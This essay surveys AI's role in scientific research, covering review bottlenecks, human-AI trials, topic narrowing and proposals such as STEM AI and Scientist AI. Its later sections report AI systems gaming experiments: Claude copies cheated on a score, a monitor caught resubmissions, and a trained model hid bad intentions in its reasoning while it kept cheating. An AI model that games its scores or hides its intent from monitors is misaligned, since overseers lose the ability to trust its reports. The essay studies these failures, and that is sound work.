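Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, give people a larger role. They use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term "adjacent possible" for whatever lies within reach of existing knowledge, and think that most published papers belong there. AI would search these possibilities far more thoroughly than people can. Scientists would create new concepts, decide which possibilities matter and work out what AI's discoveries mean. The essay calls this understanding "a human and communal responsibility". But having that responsibility doesn't mean scientists can fulfil it, and mathematicians are still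 struggling to understand the Riemann proof.

Models are arguably worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining results. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) thinks universities would be unwise to reorganise around those skills, because models improve faster than universities change. This is a good reason not to base a career on AI's current weaknesses. It doesn't support the sceptics' case, though, because their first premise fails if AI learns to ask good questions.

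For now, a little human direction can have a large effect. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) records every human intervention in a project where an AI agent searched for better AI model designs. People made only strategic decisions, while the agent chose hypotheses, wrote code and interpreted results. When they asked for bolder ideas and listed five possible directions as examples, the agent went on to try versions of all five. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) likewise argues that expertise is most valuable at a few points, such as forming a hypothesis or reviewing the design of an experiment, and that having people approve every step would cancel the time saved.

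However, AI also makes errors of judgement between those points. GPT-6 Astra's badly chosen token budget was a routine setting that a supervisor would normally delegate. If a scientist led 100 digital researchers, as Clark imagined, and spent an entire 40-hour week supervising them, she could give each one 24 minutes.

### How much an expert can review

Suppose that an AI writes 100 research proposals, of which two are good, and that an automatic filter passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. On average it passes 1.6 good proposals and 9.8 bad ones. An expert then has about 11 to review, and about 14% of them are good. In general, if a share q of the proposals is good and the filter passes a share s of the good ones and f of the bad ones, the share of good proposals among those it passes is:

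qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the filter. It assumes that the expert needs an hour for each proposal, never makes a mistake and always has more proposals waiting.

| Filter | Proposals to review, out of 100 | Share that are good | Good proposals found in ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Passes 80% of good and 50% of bad ones | 50.6 | 3% | 0.3 |
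| Passes 80% of good and 10% of bad ones | 11.4 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Passes 80% of good and 1% of bad ones | 2.6 | 62% | 6.2 |

The filter in the original example makes the expert seven times as productive. But if she has ten hours a week for reviewing, she reaches her limit once the AI writes about 88 proposals a week. To find more good proposals, she would need a better filter, a better AI, more colleagues or a faster way to review. The filter also discards a fifth of the good proposals, and if it was trained on past successes, the ones it discards may include the most original.

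Real filters may be worse than the one in the example. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on GPT-5.5's freelance projects was much more lenient than people, and must have passed between 12% and 19% of the bad projects. Zhang Zheng, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, describes another case in 知识分子's *AI让科研变成“科学自动机”，副作用是什么？* (2026). An AI system called FARS wrote 100 short papers about AI in 228 hours. An automated reviewer gave them an average score of 5.05, compared with 4.21 for people's submissions to a leading conference. But a professor in Shanghai told Zhang that they would rank in the bottom half among typical doctoral students' papers. That is one person's impression, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which people found fabricated or unsupported claims in AI-written papers that had passed automated review.

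Mathematicians met the same problem in a project called First Proof, when they gave AI ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their own research. Panidapu wrote in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that AI solved six to eight of them, but Litt wrote that the solutions sat among "an enormous amount of garbage". Mathematicians can increasingly use the proof checker Lean to throw out wrong proofs, while most other scientists have to find the mistakes themselves. Many already spend a good part of the time AI saves them checking its output.

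Experts can also misjudge a proposal however long they spend reading it, so reading may be a poor substitute for trying the idea. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises a set of experiments in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out both kinds of idea, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects.

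Working in teams can make it harder to review AI output. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave 12 AI researchers in three teams 100 minutes to produce a paper with whatever AI tools they liked. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output unchanged and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. All three teams complained that they couldn't absorb so much material, and one decided to design its experiment without AI. The observers may have missed some decisions, and with so little time the teams might have skipped steps without AI too. But each member used a separate chatbot, so colleagues often couldn't see where an idea had come from.

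Jimenez and colleagues suggest that journals use software to check code, data, statistics and citations, so that human referees can concentrate on ideas. In the example, halving the time the expert spends on each proposal would double the number of good ones the expert finds, but AI could double its output of proposals much more easily.

### Trials of people working with AI

If people can supply the missing judgement, people working with AI should do better than people or AI alone. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested this in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026). They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers from the original data. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead and guided it as little as possible.

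The AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of the results, 57 percentage points below the teams without AI. The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the teams without AI, so human judgement made up for ChatGPT's weaknesses. But ChatGPT brought no measurable benefit, and the assisted teams found fewer major errors than the teams without it, perhaps because they trusted it too much.

The trial is already out of date as a test of AI, because the researchers published a first version in January 2025. By June 2026 another paper reported in its title that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). Reproducing a known result is also a fairly technical task, so the trial provides little evidence about choosing questions.

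*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that by comparing 70 one-page research proposals by student teams, some of which worked with AI. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality between proposals written with and without AI. Revising a proposal improved it whether or not the team had used AI. However, GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals higher scores, which is another reason to be wary of automatic filters. The comparison is weak because teams with and without AI worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases.

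There is better evidence that people and AI have different strengths. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models and 73 social scientists to predict which features of academic papers are associated with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and to explain why. They scored each prediction from −1 (completely wrong) to 1 (perfect), with 0 meaning no better than guessing.

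| Predictions about racial inequality | Scientists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single features, average individual | 0.411 | 0.416 |
| Single features, whole group combined | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Pairs of features, average individual | 0.128 | 0.400 |
| Pairs of features, whole group combined | 0.348 | 0.528 |

Individual models were much better than individual scientists at the harder task of predicting how pairs of features act together. For single features, combining the group's predictions helped the scientists more than the models, because the scientists' predictions were more varied. The models also changed their theories more readily when the evidence contradicted them. Independent raters who didn't know the source preferred the models' theories, which were more elaborate, but the extra detail was not associated with better predictions. People who review AI's ideas could easily make the same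 mistake. Li and colleagues did not report a group in which people and AI worked together, so it remains to be tested whether they do better together.

Other experiments suggest that people often don't supply the missing judgement. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which Sankaran and Banerjee cite, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than AI and worsen them where AI was better. This favours giving people the decisions they make better than AI, but it also means that human involvement could make results worse as AI improves.

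AI researchers have tried adding human advice to an automated project. In *RSI-Master* (2026), a system that tries to improve a model was stuck at 23.33% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. After an expert suggested a new strategy, it reached 26.67% in less than two hours, while a run without advice made no progress in its 12-hour limit. But the contest has only 30 problems, so the score rose from seven right answers to eight, and a single comparison like this could easily be luck.

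*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a six-day study in which AI did badly when left alone with an open-ended project. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers, but no scientific help. It did a lot of engineering and wrote two papers, but experts rejected both because neither made real progress on its problem. The study didn't test how much a few hours of expert advice would have improved the papers.

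### Whether AI narrows the choice of topics

Scientists may also use their judgement less well if they pick whichever problems AI makes easy. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, looked for signs of this in papers from six natural sciences published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total, and its labels for a sample agreed well with experts’ labels.

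AI seems to be good for scientists' careers. Scientists who used it published more papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as others. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took batches of papers and found the centre c of each batch. If the papers' positions are p₁ to pₙ, the "knowledge extent" of the batch is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

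extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

The 4.6% narrowing that Bisht and colleagues cite is the difference in median extent between AI papers and other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were focusing on the same popular results without building on each other's work. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and had little to do with how popular or well funded a topic already was.

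The study is weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science than its title suggests. It compares AI papers with other papers, and papers that share any tool probably cover fewer topics than papers in general. Studies that use electron microscopes, for instance, mostly concern very small structures, but that doesn't show that the microscope narrowed biology. AI narrows a field only if work that uses it replaces more varied work, and less than 1% of the papers used AI. Most of the AI was also older and more specialised than today's language models, although early data on the newer models showed a similar pattern. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

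Other studies of published papers partly disagree. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI-based work generally covered a narrower range of topics. But *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and receive more citations. Both findings could be right, since a paper on a popular topic can still combine ideas in a new way.

The risk is more direct when AI proposes the topics. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared human papers to ideas in the same research areas from five AI research systems, run with five language models. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the papers. Scientists who choose from an AI's list can judge only the ideas on it.

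This may change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Gans in which weak or moderate AI encourages scientists to fill in details of familiar subjects, and only sufficiently capable AI encourages them to explore. Funders could also act now. Jimenez and colleagues want them to pay for unfashionable methods and to track how varied their projects are, which few do.

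### Whether scientists will keep their judgement

Today's scientists learned their judgement by doing much of the work that they now give to AI. Zhang argues in 知识分子 that nobody acquires taste without years of frustrating research. He tells of a doctoral student who used an elegant mathematical method that brought no improvement. When the supervisor asked why, the student didn't know, because an AI had suggested the method. Zhang answers the objection that newspaper editors judge articles well without writing any by noting that editors used to be reporters. He worries that the next generation of scientists may never do the equivalent of reporting.

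*Charting a Course for AI in Science*, by Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, similarly argues that reading the literature and collecting data give researchers the familiarity they need to interpret results. It cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% thought they had enough training in them.

In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, so AI may be reducing the number of positions in which people learn to do research. But the juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects. It's impossible to tell from these figures whether they had learned better judgement or had just published more.

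Experiments outside research show that AI can hinder learning, depending on how students use it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practise mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm.

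Experienced people may lose skills too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from choosing a research problem, and a comparable study of research taste would have to follow young scientists for years.

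AI might also help people who have few chances to learn from experts. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomly chose about half of 31,000 new papers and sent their authors AI-written comments. Those authors posted 12.55% more revisions in the following month than the others. Since few authors revise so soon, that is only about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effects were clearest among early-career researchers and those outside English-speaking countries. But Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the papers, or their authors' judgement, got better.

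Mathematicians are already discussing how to keep training people when AI can prove the theorems that students used to work on. András Juhász, who worked with DeepMind on knots, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that they should protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but should not leave problems unsolved just to preserve the old way of working. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians receive academic credit for "motivated explanations", as they now do for proofs of open problems. Students would then have a professional reason to spend months working out why an AI's proof succeeds, and could gain some of the judgement that people used to develop by finding proofs themselves.

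## Systems kept narrow on purpose, and AI for alignment research

Some AI safety researchers have wanted to create AI with one-sided ability deliberately, though most researchers treat it as a shortcoming. An AI with extensive knowledge of chemistry and none of people would have difficulty deceiving or manipulating anyone. In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal of this kind called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Unlike AlphaFold, the model could work on many different problems.

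### Why leave people out

A year earlier, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* for AI that doesn't model people. They imagine asking an advanced AI to design a transit system for a new city. Engineers first try it on invented cities, and the designs look good to them. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the engineers' approval is weak evidence that the designs are good, because the AI has learned to satisfy the same human judgement that the engineers use to check its work.

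Suppose half of the AI's designs are sound and sound designs always pass inspection. If unsound designs pass 10% of the time, then 91% of passing designs are sound. If the AI has learned what inspectors like, and its unsound designs pass 80% of the time, only 56% are. These numbers are invented, but they show why Kumar and Garrabrant would trust a good-looking design more if it came from a system whose knowledge was limited to transport.

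They also worry about programming errors. A bug that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving AI would make it fail at puzzles, but the same bug in an AI that had learned what people value might make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. A good model of human psychology would also help an AI predict which security holes people overlook. Hubinger adds that a system that models people, who have goals, may be more likely to develop goals of its own.

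One objection to keeping a STEM AI ignorant of people is that they could no longer supervise how it reasons, because an AI that learns from their corrections also learns about them. Hubinger also didn't think this ignorance would be enough for safety, because a STEM AI might build a second AI without the same restrictions.

### Whether such a system could do broad science

AlphaFold shows that an AI can be valuable to science without any knowledge of people. Hubinger gave protein folding and nanotechnology as examples of problems a STEM AI might solve, and thought cures for major diseases could follow.

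Many other problems need more knowledge of the world. To design a faster computer chip, an AI has to know what existing factories can make, which materials suppliers sell and what customers will use the chip for. In medicine, developers could teach it human biochemistry without psychology, but treatments for pain or depression depend on what patients report, and anyone planning a clinical trial has to allow for people who stop taking their pills. The system couldn't do research in psychology or economics. It would also lose most of the benefit of wide reading, because scientific papers are full of people arguing with one another.

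Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty. Somebody would have to turn each useful task into a precise problem that can be solved without knowledge of people. Scientists would therefore have to make nearly all the decisions about what to work on and how to frame it, as they did when they set up the CASP contest for protein structure prediction.

Keeping information about people out of the training data would also be hard. An engineering textbook with steps 18 centimetres high reveals roughly how long people's legs are. If its exercises run from easy to hard, it also reveals what people find difficult. Defenders can reply that the AI can know some things about people as long as it knows too little to manipulate them, and the height of a step won't help it trick a security guard. A much stricter proposal is to use only data that would be equally likely if octopus-like beings had built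 the AI in a universe with different physics. That would exclude almost all data about real factories, and critics think only a few narrow optimisation problems would be left.

Developers would also have to train a model from scratch on filtered data, because today's leading models have already learned from the internet. Recent experiments suggest that filtering can work for a small topic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material related to biological weapons, about 8–9% of the data, according to the University of Oxford (2025). The model kept its general knowledge and resisted attempts to teach it the missing material with more than 300 million tokens of further training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reduced a model's advantage over guessing on a test of weapons knowledge by 33% without harming its useful abilities. *Shaping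 capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that its method became more effective as models got larger.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to lack one dangerous skill. They apply much less to STEM AI, because nearly everything people write mentions people. Filtering out that writing would leave little ordinary language, and scientists could no longer explain a problem to the model as Levent Alpöge did when he worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in computer-generated environments instead of on human text. That might produce a good problem solver, but people would still have to translate their problems for it.

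### Broad knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to let AI know as much as possible but give it no goals of its own. His nonprofit, LawZero, calls its design "Scientist AI". At its centre is the Predictor, described by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Given a statement y, some background information x and a body of evidence D, the Predictor estimates the probability that y is true:

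P(y | x, D)

Before training, software would label most texts as claims somebody made, not as facts. A data set from 1980 would record that most doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers, and the Predictor would treat this as something to explain. It would separately estimate the probability that bacteria were the cause. In principle this answers Thomas Wolf's complaint that AI merely repeats what a field believes. But there was little evidence for bacteria in 1980, so an estimate based on it would probably have been low.

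Training would reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. It would therefore have no incentive to flatter or manipulate anyone. Separate code would carry out any actions, after asking the Predictor how much harm they might cause. Let p be the probability of a particular harm if the system gives an answer, and p₀ the probability if it stays silent. The code withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold α:

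ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

If an answer would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 would block it.

This safeguard fails if the Predictor underestimates the harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that a disaster would require many coordinated errors of this kind, that very few possible predictors make them, and that training doesn't push the system towards making them. They prove that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely if certain assumptions hold, including one about how rare these coordinated errors are.

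So far the case is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling software must do but don't supply a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions, and says the argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the Predictor. Bengio doesn't think a technical solution will be enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has set up a governance board partly for this reason.

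LawZero expects Scientist AI to suggest hypotheses in fields from medicine to climate change. This is more plausible than it would be for a STEM AI, because the Predictor could learn what patients need from medical papers. The Predictor would also have the knowledge needed to deceive an inspector, so its safety depends on its having no goal that deception would serve. It is also unclear whether prediction can be kept separate from planning. To predict which experiment an excellent biologist would run next, a system may have to search for a good experiment itself. Scientists would want to ask many questions like this, so the safety argument has to cover such questions.

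### Why alignment research may fall behind

Hubinger also thought STEM AI couldn't do alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend, because its safety would depend on not thinking about people. It could speed up technology, including the development of more powerful AI, without helping to make that AI safe.

General models can work on alignment, but their uneven ability raises a similar worry. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares fields by how people check the work. Much research on making AI more capable can be measured by a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Experimental sciences rarely have a single number, but later experiments expose mistakes. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can check work only by thinking and arguing, and they often keep disagreeing.

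Some alignment research is conceptual, such as deciding whether a safety method will still work on an AI far more capable than any that researchers can test. If training improves AI fastest where answers are easy to check, AI will speed up capability research more than it speeds up this conceptual work. Mistakes in alignment research may also do more harm. A laboratory can repeat a failed training run, but it might release a dangerous system because of a flawed safety argument.

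Carlsmith replies that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments. In one he cites, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the model learned to hide them while continuing to cheat. Such experiments run at the speed of computers, and many need less computing power than capability research does. OpenAI's agents already complete many short research tasks unaided, and running experiments on models takes similar skills.

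He also thinks that automated experiments could make conceptual work easier to check. Researchers could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to find those results, for instance by having two copies of it debate. If the method works on questions with known answers, there is more reason to trust it on open questions. The argument is weakest in moving from physics to alignment, where it is harder to tell whether the method has worked.

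Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that AI could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Researchers could also combine correct studies wrongly by overlooking assumptions the studies share, and copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to a single study, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%.

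### What Claude has done in alignment research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a problem with a clear score. A weak model had to teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the gap between the two that the student recovers:

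(student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

Two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and reached 0.23. Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Its best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, using tasks not used to develop it. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full production system. Some copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher.

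Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might compensate for a lack of research taste. This fits the argument that testing can replace judgement when ideas are easy to test. The company also expects the main bottleneck to become evaluating ideas rather than coming up with them.

A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Claude's best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on a test that Claude had not seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

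For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. Claude beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours Claude, because it could test and revise about 150 methods per problem while the researchers could not revise theirs. In a fairer test of human judgement, copies of Claude that started from a researcher's idea did no better than copies that chose their own direction.

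Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released closed 72%. The test covered the same ten problems, though, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

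A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues warn that a model trying harder to avoid detection might do worse things. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers can't quickly test hundreds of fixes for those.

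People had chosen the ten problems and the tests for measuring them. Models did badly when METR asked them to design new evaluations, so it may be harder for AI to discover an unknown safety problem than to reduce one that people can already measure.
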